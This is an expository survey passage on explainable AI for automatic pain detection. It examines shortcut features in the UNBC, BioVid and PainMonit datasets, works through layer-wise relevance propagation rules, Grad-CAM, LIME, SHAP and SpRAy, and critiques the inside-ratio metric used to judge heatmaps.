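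### Testing a shoulder-pain network on heat pain

People in a dataset may also behave in ways specific to that experiment. Prajod, Huber and André (2022), in *Using Explainable AI to Identify Differences Between Clinical and Experimental Pain Detection*, trained one network on shoulder pain from UNBC and another on heat pain from BioVid, then tested each on both datasets. Both networks started from the same CNN, which already recognised emotions in AffectNet pictures.

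For BioVid, the study used only the highest heat level and the pain-free baseline, with one frame from each clip, taken four seconds in. It left out 20 of the 87 participants because they showed no visible reaction. The test sets contained four people from UNBC and 15 from BioVid.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Painful images recognised | Pain-free images recognised | Average of the two |
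|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder pain | Shoulder pain | 83% | 88% | 71% | 80% |
| Shoulder pain | Heat pain | 59% | 90% | 28% | 59% |
| Heat pain | Heat pain | 70% | 54% | 87% | 70% |
| Heat pain | Shoulder pain | 67% | 61% | 80% | 71% |

The accuracies are not directly comparable, because the two test sets contain different shares of painful images. The published figures imply that about 69% of the UNBC test images were painful, so always answering "pain" would do about as well on them as the heat-pain network, which scored 67%. The last column is a fairer comparison, since a constant answer always scores 50% there. By that measure, the heat-pain network did no worse on the other dataset, while the shoulder-pain network fell from 80% to 59%, with all of the loss coming from pain-free faces.

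These figures are rough. The UNBC test set has only four people, so one person with an unusual face could change the result by many points. Leaving out the people who didn't react also makes the BioVid task easier than it would be in a hospital, where staff can't exclude patients with expressionless faces.

### Probing for closed eyes and visible teeth

Prajod, Huber and André next compared what the two networks had learned by making LRP heatmaps of each test image for both networks and subtracting one heatmap from the other. The shoulder-pain network seemed to give more weight to the eyes, especially closed ones, and the heat-pain network to the mouth, especially when the teeth were visible.

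They checked these impressions with a concept probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations to see whether they encode a given concept. For closed eyes, the procedure was:

1. Two of the researchers marked every image in the combined test sets according to whether both eyes were closed. A third person settled disagreements.
2. They ran every image through both networks and stored the output of the last pooling layer.
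3. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on half of the stored outputs to detect closed eyes, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.
4. They repeated this 500 times with different halves and averaged the F1 scores.

A higher score means that it is easier to read the concept from that network's activations.

| Concept | Shoulder-pain network | Heat-pain network |
|---|---|---|
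| Closed eyes | 81.6% | 78.4% |
| Visible teeth | 73.5% | 82.5% |

Both differences were statistically significant and remained so when the researchers retrained the networks four more times. But the 500 repetitions all used the same images of 19 people, so the significance test can't show whether the differences would hold for other people. The difference for closed eyes is only about three points.

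The probe may also have used a shortcut. About 90% of the images with visible teeth came from BioVid, so the probe could have detected teeth partly by recognising the dataset. Even a reliable result would not show whether the network uses the concept to detect pain.

*Do Deep Neural Networks Forget Facial Action Units?* (Prajod, Schiller and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study from the same group, used this method to examine what an emotion-recognition network loses when it learns to detect pain. The researchers retrained the network on 1,000 UNBC images, froze its internal layers, and trained new output layers to recognise emotions again. The network had become worse at recognising surprise and contempt. Heatmaps suggested that it gave less weight to raised upper eyelids (AU5) and dimples (AU14), neither of which is in the PSPI formula.

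The probe results were consistent with this, but the changes were small. The F1 score fell from 84.4% to 83.9% for AU5 and from 74.1% to 72.4% for AU14. A decrease is plausible because training on pain alone does not reward a network for keeping features that distinguish surprise from other expressions. But changes this small can hardly explain the whole loss.

### Are closed eyes a sign of pain?

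The result for closed eyes fits how people behaved in the two experiments. Dai and colleagues noticed that the UNBC patients looked at the camera, closing their eyes only when they blinked or were in pain. Of the 20 BioVid participants they examined, many kept their eyes closed for most of the experiment and some for all of it. Prajod, Huber and André found closed eyes in about 20% of their pain-free BioVid test images and suggest this as a plausible reason for the shoulder-pain network's errors.

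Closed eyes can explain only some of the network's errors on pain-free BioVid images. The network misclassified 72% of these images, and the eyes were closed in about 20%. Even if it misclassified every image with closed eyes, it also misclassified at least 52 of the 80 or so in every 100 with open eyes. That is an error rate of 65%, compared with 29% for pain-free images from the network's own dataset. Some other difference must also matter, such as the camera, the lighting or the way the volunteers' faces look at rest.

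The Action Unit classifier that had worked on posed pain also did badly on BioVid. When Dai and colleagues counted a clip as painful if the classifier detected pain in at least one frame, it flagged 56.8% of the clips with the strongest heat but also 41.5% of the baseline clips. Requiring five painful frames in a row reduced these figures to 38.5% and 27.5%. Leaving out the background and the person's identity doesn't help if facial movements mean something different in the new dataset.

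It is unclear whether closed eyes should count as a shortcut feature. Eye closure (AU43) is part of PSPI, and Gkikas and colleagues still listed it as a behavioural cue of pain in 2026. If a patient's eyes squeeze shut when somebody moves their sore shoulder, a network can reasonably use that as evidence of pain.

A sleeping face also scores on the PSPI, because closed eyes alone (AU43 at 1, everything else at 0) give a PSPI of 1. The earlier UNBC results that *Pain in 3D* compares all use a pain threshold of 1, so a sleeping patient would be labelled as in pain. A threshold of 3, as Dai and colleagues used, avoids this error but also discards frames with weaker expressions of pain.

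How well closed eyes indicate pain depends on how often people close their eyes without being in pain. Suppose patients have their eyes closed in 60% of painful moments. If they close them in only 5% of pain-free moments, closed eyes are 12 times as likely during pain. On a ward where pain-free patients have their eyes closed half the time, the ratio is only 1.2, and the cue is almost useless. A network trained in the first setting would give closed eyes too much weight on the ward and raise false alarms. Closed eyes can therefore be a target feature in an arm-movement test and a shortcut feature among sedated or sleeping patients.

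Visible teeth may be a real sign of pain that some labels miss. Prajod, Huber and André cite research that identified an open mouth as one of four facial patterns of pain. PSPI leaves out the Action Units for parting the lips and opening the mouth (AU25, AU26 and AU27), so a UNBC frame with an open mouth may have a pain-free label. BioVid labels depend on the temperature of the heat stimulus, so a network trained on BioVid can learn to treat an open mouth as a sign of pain. The heat-pain network's use of visible teeth may therefore be a real advantage, although it could also cause errors when patients laugh or talk.

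This ambiguity makes heatmaps easy to over-interpret. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness, Generalizability, and Explainability of Video Swin Transformers*, Rau (2024) trained several video models on UNBC with a patient-level split and averaged the heatmaps of 100 correctly detected painful images. The average highlighted the eyes and nose, which Rau took as confirmation that the model used regions related to pain. However, all the models performed poorly on BioVid, and a bright area around the eyes could mean either tightened eyelids (AU7), which PSPI counts as a sign of pain, or just closed eyes.

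### Skin conductance and the timing of the stimulus

Skin conductance recordings contain no background or clothing, but skin conductance responds to much more than pain. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Pain Research*, Gouverneur, Li and colleagues (2023) compared ways of distinguishing no pain from the strongest heat pain in two datasets, BioVid and PainMonit (52 people). They tested every trained model on people not in its training data.

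A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 91.7% accuracy on PainMonit and 83.6% on BioVid. Six types of neural network did about as well, and the best of them reached 84.5% on BioVid. The researchers then tried a rule that needs no training: answer "pain" if skin conductance is higher at the end of the recording window than at the beginning. This was right in 88.5% of cases on PainMonit and 81.8% on BioVid. Another rule, which answers "pain" if the highest value comes well after the lowest, reached 90.1% on PainMonit. The researchers found these rules by trial and error on the same data, so the figures may be slightly too high, but rules this simple can overfit only a little.

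The neural networks seem to have learned something similar. Gouverneur and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, to a CNN. Rising parts of the conductance signal mattered more for "pain", and falling parts for "no pain".

Skin conductance rises with arousal, which strong emotions and demanding tasks can cause as well as pain. Gouverneur and colleagues suspect that such unrelated events explain many of the random forest's false alarms. The classification task they used can't separate these causes. The painful windows always contain the hottest stimulus and the pain-free ones contain no painful heat, so a model could be detecting pain, the heat itself or a reaction to something happening. PainMonit also includes a non-painful stimulus, and comparing it with the painful ones would be a harder and more useful test than comparing the strongest pain with the baseline.

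Like closed eyes, the cue is reasonable in a quiet laboratory, where volunteers have little to react to except the heat, but unreliable on a ward, where patients may be frightened, confused or in the middle of an unpleasant but painless procedure.

The rule also depends on the experiment's timing, because it detects the start of a reaction. Laboratory stimuli usually last a few seconds, while pain in hospital can continue for hours. *Pseudo-labeling based adaptations of pain domain classifiers* (Ricken, Gruss and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models trained on short stimuli detected less pain near the end of a one-minute stimulus than near its beginning. People get used to heat, so part of this decline may reflect a real drop in pain. But a detector that relies on rising conductance would show the same pattern even if the pain stayed constant, because conductance cannot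 rise forever.

Ricken and colleagues tried to adapt models from short to long pain stimuli in X-ITE. They divided each one-minute stimulus into short windows, used a model to label the windows, and added them to the training data. With heart, muscle and skin signals combined, accuracy on long stimuli rose by 2.4 points to 80.4% for electrical pain and by 2.8 points to 70.0% for heat. There were only about 245 long recordings of each type, so these gains amount to six or seven more recordings classified correctly. They also note that medication can change body signals. This matters in hospitals, where many patients receive drugs that the healthy volunteers had not taken.

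### Age, dementia and identity

Few training datasets include people with dementia. *Emotion expressions and cognitive impairments in the elderly*, a review of contactless methods, names the University of Regina's Pain in Severe Dementia dataset as one of the few that do.

*Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes a comparison by Taati and colleagues, who tested existing face-analysis software on older people with dementia and older people living independently. Their faces showed various degrees of pain. Human experts provided the correct Action Units and the correct positions of facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes. The software located landmarks significantly less accurately in people with dementia. Both groups were old, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. Retraining the software on faces from both groups helped.

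The approach that worked best for Dai and colleagues first measures Action Units and then computes a pain score from them, which can keep out the background and much of the person's identity. But if the software misplaces the eyebrow on patients with dementia, it may also misjudge AU4, and the pain score then depends partly on whether the patient has dementia. A good average result on healthy volunteers would not reveal this error.

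Identity is a related problem, because some people's resting faces look more like pain than others'. *Pain in 3D* (2025) gives its network a neutral picture of the same person to compare with the current frame, and reports that this separates identity from expression. Its evidence is how consistently the network ranks frames, which is weaker than changing the identity and checking whether the output stays the same. The method also needs a pain-free picture of each patient, which may be hard to get for someone with dementia and constant pain.

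*From Deception to Perception* (2025) uses deepfakes, realistic face images made or altered by software, to measure bias in pain assessment. In principle, researchers can use these images to change a patient's apparent age or skin colour while keeping the expression the same. But both human observers and AI models judge pain from small muscle movements. If the software deepens the crease between the brows while making a face look older, a higher pain score could be a correct response to the new expression rather than a bias against older people.

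## Tracing a decision back to pixels

A heatmap can suggest which cues a pain network used, but its appearance depends on how the explanation method divides the network's score among the pixels. Weitz et al. and Prajod et al. made their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network from the output to the image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder et al., 2015) introduced the method.

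### Sharing the score among neurons

LRP starts by running the image through the network and storing the activation of every neuron, which is the value it passes on to the next layer. The relevance of the output neuron is its score, f(x). Each neuron k then shares its relevance R_k among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each one contributed. The share that goes to neuron j is:

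R_j←k = (a_j × w_jk / Σ_i a_i × w_ik) × R_k

Here a_j is the activation of neuron j, and w_jk is the weight on its connection to neuron k. The sum in the denominator covers all the neurons that feed k. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from them. For example, shares of 4 and −1 give it a relevance of 3, which it then divides among its own inputs. The procedure repeats layer by layer down to the pixels. In a colour image, each pixel's relevance is the sum of its red, green and blue values.

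The shares each neuron passes on add up to its relevance, so the total stays the same in every layer, and the relevance of all the pixels adds up to f(x). *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares this conservation property to electric current, which splits at a junction without loss. Conservation lets researchers add up the relevance inside a region, such as the eyes, and compare it with the total, which is the idea behind the inside ratio.

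Conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible explanation, however. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that shares the score according to the size of each contribution and ignores its sign. The total is correct, but even inputs that counted against the decision appear to support it. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, which many rules can satisfy.

### One neuron under different rules

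Suppose the output neuron for pain has two inputs. The first responds to a lowered brow, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 2. The second responds to a smile, with an activation of 1 and a weight of −1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 4 and −1, which add up to a score of 3.

The basic rule gives the brow 4/3 × 3 = 4 and the smile −1/3 × 3 = −1. The positive-only rule leaves out negative contributions, so the brow gets all 3 and the smile gets 0. The alpha-beta rule handles the two kinds of contribution separately:

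R_j←k = (α × share of positive contributions − β × share of negative contributions) × R_k, where α − β = 1

With α = 2 and β = 1, the brow gets 2 × 3 = 6 and the smile gets −1 × 3 = −3. (Some papers write a plus sign in the formula and require α + β = 1, so the same setting appears there as β = −1.)

| Rule | Brow | Smile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Positive-only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
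| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Gamma (γ = 1) | 3.43 | −0.43 | 3 |
| Epsilon (ε = 1) | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| Flat | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Heatmaps usually show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. In this example, the smile would appear a quarter as strong as the brow under the basic rule, half as strong under the alpha-beta rule and not at all under the positive-only rule. The alpha-beta ratio doesn't depend on how much the smile mattered. If the smile's weight were −0.01 instead of −1, its relevance would still be negative and half the size of the brow's. A dark blue area therefore isn't necessarily strong evidence against pain.

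The gamma rule is a compromise between the basic and positive-only rules. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before sharing the relevance, so negative contributions count for less as γ grows.

The epsilon rule handles contributions that nearly cancel. If the smile's weight were −3.9, the contributions would be 4 and −3.9, which sum to only 0.1. The relevance of a neuron in the middle of a network can exceed its activation. If this neuron's relevance were 1, the basic rule would assign its inputs 40 and −39. The epsilon rule adds a constant ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 1, the inputs get about 3.6 and −3.5, but about 91% of the relevance is lost. Smaller values of ε lose less.

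The flat rule gives every input the same share, regardless of its activation or weight. In the example, even an input with a weight of zero would get 1.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that, under some rules, LRP can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. This does little harm in the first layer, where each neuron covers only a few neighbouring pixels, so the flat rule only blurs the heatmap slightly.

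### Why researchers mix the rules

Using one rule for the whole network tends to work badly. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, compared heatmaps for a photograph of a cat and a dog. The basic rule produced a noisy heatmap in their deep network. The alpha-beta rule produced a cleaner one but highlighted almost the same areas for "cat" as for "dog". A pain heatmap with this fault would look much like the heatmap for disgust, whichever features the network used to tell the two apart.

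The usual solution is to use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, and the flat rule in the first layer or first few layers. Using the flat rule in more layers makes the heatmap coarser. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used a similar mixture for microscope images of tissue, with ε = 1 in the classification layer. *Verifying Deep Learning-based Decisions for Facial Expression Recognition* (Rieger, Kollmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted the best mixture from Kohlbrenner and colleagues for a network that detects pain-related Action Units.

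Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested the mixtures on two large photograph collections by measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object. Mixed rules were better at locating the objects and distinguishing the classes. This test is fair only if the network uses the object, so they first covered either the object or the background with an average colour. Covering the object lowered the score more.

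Developers of a pain network can compare rules by pixel-flipping, which removes the pixels with the highest relevance first and records how quickly the score falls. A better heatmap should produce a steeper fall. Developers can't choose a rule by seeing which one puts the most relevance on the face, because they are trying to find out whether the network uses the face. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) notes that researchers have to adjust the rules' parameters, or mix the rules differently, for each dataset. A published pain heatmap is therefore hard to interpret if the paper doesn't state which rules produced it.

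### Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP

Several other methods also produce heatmaps, but they measure different things. The simplest, sensitivity analysis, uses the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) compared it with LRP on a network that played the video game Breakout. LRP highlighted the ball, and later also the tunnel the network was digging through the wall of bricks. The gradient was strongest around the ball, at places where the ball would have changed the score most, and did not highlight the tunnel. In a pain network, the gradient could be large at a relaxed brow because lowering the brow would raise the score, even though the brow had contributed nothing to the current score.

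Grad-CAM uses gradients in a later layer, usually the last convolution layer. It weights each feature map in that layer by the average gradient of the score with respect to the map, adds the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For an image 224 pixels wide, the last convolution layer often has only 7 by 7 positions, so each covers 32 pixels of the image's width. On a close-up of a face, one position could include both the eyebrow and the eyelid.

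LIME, which Weitz and colleagues also used, doesn't need access to the network's internals. It greys out random combinations of patches of the image and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores, with one weight for each patch. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that methods of this kind take longer and give only approximate explanations.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A patch's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the patches could be revealed. Suppose a pain score is 0 with everything hidden, 1 with only the brow visible, 4 with only a bed rail visible and 4 with both. If the brow appears first, it adds 1 and the rail adds 3. If the rail appears first, it adds 4 and the brow adds nothing. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for the brow and 3.5 for the rail.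 Covering only the brow in the full image would leave the score at 4, which would wrongly suggest that the network had learned nothing about brows.

With 50 patches there are over a thousand trillion combinations, so SHAP has to estimate these averages from a sample or use faster methods that depend on the type of model. The results of both SHAP and LIME also depend on what replaces a hidden patch. A grey rectangle over the eyes is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may respond to the rectangle itself.

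| Method | Finest detail | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | One pixel | Access to weights and activations | Evidence against the decision, under positive-only rules |
| Grad-CAM | One position in a late layer | Access to activations and gradients | Small or neighbouring cues, and evidence against the decision |
| LIME | One patch | Many runs of the network | Cues smaller than a patch, and combinations of cues |
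| SHAP | Usually one patch | Usually many runs of the network | Cues smaller than a patch |

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey, cites a comparison in which LRP took 1 to 2 seconds, LIME 22 seconds and SHAP 108 seconds. At those speeds, explaining all 48,398 UNBC frames would take roughly a day or less with LRP, 12 days with LIME and 60 days with SHAP. The absolute times depend on the computer and the network, but the differences matter when examining a whole dataset.

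All four methods have difficulty with a cue that has no specific location, such as the lighting in the hypothetical hospital. Greying out one patch leaves the lighting visible in the rest of the image. LRP may spread the relevance of the lighting over the whole picture, including the face, where it would look as if the network was using the expression. Heatmaps have other weaknesses, some of which affect whether they can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects.

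### Vision transformers

Many newer systems use vision transformers instead of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. Every layer updates each patch's list using information from the other patches. The network calculates how much each of the others contributes. These attention weights change from image to image, whereas the weights in a convolution layer are fixed after training.

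This makes it less obvious how to divide relevance. Suppose one patch attends to another with a weight of 0.8, and the other patch's value is 5, so the contribution is 0.8 × 5 = 4. One rule could assign all 4 to the value. Another could assign 2 to the value and 2 to the attention weight and trace both back, because the weight also depends on the image. Normalisation steps need their own rules too, and the usual mixture of rules for convolutional networks doesn't cover any of these cases.

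Some researchers display the attention weights, which show where a patch drew its information from but not whether that information raised or lowered the pain score.

Gkikas and Tsiknakis (2024), in *A Full Transformer-based Framework for Automatic Pain Estimation using Videos*, made relevance maps for a transformer trained on BioVid. The system divides each frame into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and each patch into pieces of 4 by 4. It reached 73.28% accuracy in distinguishing no pain from the strongest heat, testing each person with a model trained on the others. At the start of an expression, the maps highlighted what Gkikas and Tsiknakis call "arbitrary" areas. As the expression developed, the highlighting shifted towards areas such as the mouth and eyes.

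It is hard to tell whether the arbitrary areas affected the system's decisions. The first part of the system turns each frame into 192 numbers, and the second combines the numbers from 138 frames into a pain estimate. The maps cover only the first part, so they don't show how much each frame contributed to the estimate. The early frames may have had little influence. To find out, the researchers would have to trace the relevance from the pain estimate back through both parts.

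### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

A shortcut may affect only some of the images, and a researcher who looks at 20 heatmaps can easily miss it. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups. It works as follows:

1. Make an LRP heatmap for every image of one class, such as "pain".
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
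3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and use the links to find groups.
4. Show the groups to a person, who decides whether the network is using a sensible cue in each.

The third step uses a matrix W, which has a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 elsewhere, and a diagonal matrix D, which lists the number of links for each heatmap. SpRAy calculates the eigenvalues of L = D − W, which describe how the links are arranged. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

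For example, suppose three heatmaps highlight the face and three highlight a bed rail. If each heatmap is linked only to the other two of its kind, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The two zeros show that there are two groups. If one link joins the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one eigenvalue is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second value still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues look for such a jump because groups in real data are rarely completely separate.

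### The horse classifier that read a copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that isn't a neural network. For horses, the older model's average precision (a summary of precision at different alarm thresholds) was 80.45%, almost the same as the network's 81.60%.

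The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's often highlighted the lower left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom, often in that corner. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output for the horse barely changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model classified the car as a horse.

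SpRAy sorted the older model's horse heatmaps into four groups. One highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other parts of a riding event. The other two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures.

The deep network also used a shortcut, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected its heatmaps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the extra space by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was usually plain blue sky. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the padding, and changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Software that crops and pads faces for a pain network could introduce a similar cue.

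SpRAy groups heatmaps by where the relevance is, which is why one copyright tag produced two groups. By contrast, a cue that affects every image in the same way may not form a separate group. In pain data, many groups would probably correspond to individual people or head positions, because datasets such as UNBC have many frames of each patient. It would help to compare the groups with records of the person, session and camera.

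Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to collections with hundreds of classes. Their version scores each class by how far apart its groups are relative to the spread within them, so researchers can start with the most suspicious classes. They applied their methods to ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and to images of faces and skin lesions. A high score doesn't prove there is a shortcut, because a class may also form separate groups when people express pain in distinct ways.

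### Looking for concepts inside the network

Pixel heatmaps show where a cue is but not what it is, so the bright eye area in Rau's heatmaps was ambiguous. With concept-based methods, researchers instead look for specific features, such as closed eyes, in the network's internal activations.

Anders and colleagues use concept activation vectors, which Kim and colleagues introduced. Researchers train a concept probe using images with and without a concept such as a bed rail. Prajod and colleagues trained such a probe for closed eyes. The probe's weights define a direction in which the network's activations move when the concept appears, and researchers can check whether moving the activations in that direction changes the network's output.

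For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and the direction for "bed rail" is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the pain score with respect to these neurons is (1, 2), the effect of the rail is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so a slight move towards "bed rail" raises the pain score. If the gradient is (4, −3), the effect is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. A probe would detect the rail equally well in both cases, but the score responds to it only in the first. The test covers only small changes, and it depends on the example images. If the pictures with bed rails are also brighter, the direction will partly represent brightness.

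Researchers must suspect a concept before they can collect examples of it. Anders and colleagues get around this by running SpRAy first. If it finds a suspicious group of heatmaps, they can use that group's images as the examples, then test how strongly the network responds to the concept. Reveal2Revise, a later procedure, also combines the search for a shortcut with its removal.

LRP can also separate concepts without a set of example images. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* describes how to keep only the relevance that passes through one neuron or one map of a convolution layer, which produces a heatmap for that part of the network alone. If one map responds to closed eyes and another to glasses, LRP can produce a separate heatmap for each, even though both highlight the same pixels. Concept relevance propagation, an extension of LRP, uses this filtering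 and also shows example images that strongly involve the same neuron, so a person can work out what it responds to.

Grouping images by the relevance of the network's internal neurons, rather than the relevance of pixels, could also put images with a copyright tag in one group wherever the tag appears. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and someone still has to decide what the images in each group have in common. For a network that assesses pain, that person would need to know what pain looks like and how the researchers made the recordings.

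## Measuring whether the relevant part of the face was used

A researcher looking at a heatmap can see that the eyes are bright, but not whether they are bright enough to show that the network used them. Rieger and colleagues trained a network to detect pain-related Action Units and, instead of judging heatmaps by eye, measured how much of the relevance fell on the part of the face where each movement appears. The network did better than an established tool, but usually about half of the relevance or less was in the expected area, and they concluded that its decisions were not reasonable. The figures support this conclusion less strongly than they seem to, mainly because the researchers did not report how large the expected areas were.

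### From a face to an inside ratio

The procedure has five steps:

1. Face-detection software crops the face, scales it to 112 by 112 pixels and finds 68 landmarks, such as the ends of the eyebrows.
2. A CNN with 18 layers gives a separate output between 0 and 1 for each of eight Action Units. An output above 0.5 counts as "present", and several Action Units can be present at once.
3. For each Action Unit that the network detected correctly, LRP traces that output back to the pixels.
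4. The landmarks determine a box around the relevant part of the face, such as the area around the eyebrows for AU4.
5. The researchers divide the positive relevance inside the box by all the positive relevance in the image.

The result is the inside ratio, μ = R_in / R_tot, which counts only positive relevance. If the positive relevance adds up to 6 inside the box and 4 outside it, μ is 0.6.

The training data came from two collections of posed expressions. The Actor Study contributed 33,012 images of 20 people, and the Extended Cohn-Kanade dataset (CK+) contributed 8,657 images. Rieger and colleagues trained the network repeatedly, testing it each time on Actor Study images kept out of training. They then tested the best resulting network on 9,313 UNBC images, which show real shoulder pain. Every image contained at least one pain-related Action Unit.

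The F1 scores were:

| Action Unit | OpenFace, Actor Study | Network, Actor Study | Network, UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 (lowers brow) | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| AU6 (raises cheeks) | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| AU7 (tightens eyelids) | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| AU9 (wrinkles nose) | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| AU10 (raises upper lip) | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| AU25 (parts lips) | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| AU26 (drops jaw) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
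| AU27 (stretches mouth open) | – | 0.57 | – |

The comparison with OpenFace favours the network because the network, unlike OpenFace, was trained on other actors from the same study. Some of the scores are also less impressive than they look. The network correctly found AU7 in 13,098 of the 33,012 Actor Study images, so AU7 appears in at least 40% of them. A detector that always marked AU7 as present would have an F1 of at least 0.57, not far below the network's 0.62.

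On UNBC, every score fell. The network still did better than two earlier methods on AU4, AU6 and AU7, but one of those methods reached 0.45 on AU9 and 0.32 on AU10. A shortcut could explain the fall, but so could the difference between posed and real expressions. F1 also tends to be lower when an Action Unit is rarer, even if the network detects it equally well.

### About half of the relevance outside the box

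Rieger and colleagues calculated the average μ for each Action Unit in each dataset. The number of correctly detected frames is in brackets:

| Action Unit | Actor Study | CK+ | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | 0.50 (11,249) | 0.55 (3,753) | 0.50 (291) |
| AU6 | 0.42 (6,887) | 0.48 (2,174) | 0.50 (1,740) |
| AU7 | 0.43 (13,098) | 0.52 (2,222) | 0.57 (1,439) |
| AU9 | 0.36 (3,363) | 0.74 (1,191) | 0.69 (213) |
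| AU10 | 0.20 (3,143) | 0.52 (383) | 0.44 (7) |
| AU25 | 0.47 (13,497) | 0.35 (5,358) | 0.35 (738) |
| AU26 | 0.49 (7,537) | 0.33 (882) | 0.20 (33) |
| AU27 | 0.49 (1,214) | 0.34 (1,285) | – |

Only six of the 23 averages are above 0.5. In some of the low-scoring images where the network had correctly detected a lowered brow, the heatmap highlighted white background in the lower part of the picture, and in others it highlighted areas closer to the brows. Rieger and colleagues suspect a bias in the training data or overfitting.

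Relevance in the background is worrying, because the background can't contain a lowered brow. But it may be partly due to how the images were prepared. The pixel values were scaled from 0 to 1, which normally makes black 0 and white 1. Under most LRP rules, a pixel's share of the relevance is proportional to its value, so a white background can receive relevance where a black one would get none. Using the flat rule in the first layer avoids this. μ measures only where the bright areas of a heatmap are, not whether the heatmap reflects what the network did.

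The averages don't follow accuracy either. AU25 has the highest F1 on the Actor Study, but its μ on CK+ and UNBC is among the lowest. For AU9, the network's F1 fell from 0.48 on the Actor Study to 0.09 on UNBC, while μ rose from 0.36 to 0.69. These results suggest that μ doesn't measure how well the network had learned an Action Unit.

### How large was the box?

Suppose the relevance is spread evenly over the whole image, so that the network shows no preference for any part of it. A box that covers 20% of the image then contains 20% of the relevance, and μ is 0.2. In general, the even level of μ is the box's share of the image. A μ of 0.5 can mean very different things depending on that share:

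| Box's share of the image | Even level of μ | μ of 0.5 compared with the even level | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 10 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 0.20 | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | the same | 2 times |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.7 times | 1.4 times |

If a box covers 20% of the image and contains half of the relevance (μ = 0.5), the relevance is clearly concentrated in the box, because each pixel inside has on average four times as much relevance as a pixel outside. If the box covers half the image, the same μ is no evidence that the network relied more on the box than on the rest of the image.

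Rieger and colleagues did not report the areas of their boxes, so a reader can't tell which row applies. Their 0.50 for AU4 would be a fairly good result if the box were a narrow strip around the eyebrows. Their 0.20 for AU10 on the Actor Study could be twice the even level or well below it, depending on the box's area. It makes no sense to apply a fixed threshold of 0.5 to boxes of different sizes.

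Comparing the same Action Unit across datasets is safer, because the box should cover a similar share of each cropped face. For AU4, AU6, AU7, AU9 and AU10, μ was no lower on UNBC than on the Actor Study, although the UNBC average for AU10 comes from only seven frames, which could all show one person. For AU25 and AU26, μ was lower on UNBC, but opening the mouth also changes the size of the box around it.

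The paper that Rieger and colleagues took the ratio from had already included a correction. Kohlbrenner and colleagues divide μ by the box's share of the image:

μ_w = μ × S_tot / S_in

S_tot is the number of pixels in the image and S_in the number in the box. A value of 1 is the even level. They also listed what evenly spread relevance would score on their photographs, and it was surprisingly high:

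| Photographs | Evenly spread relevance, μ | Best LRP mixture, μ | Best LRP mixture, μ_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 0.322 | 0.532 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet | 0.547 | 0.714 | 1.90 |
| Pascal VOC, objects covering up to a quarter of the image | 0.100 | 0.307 | – |

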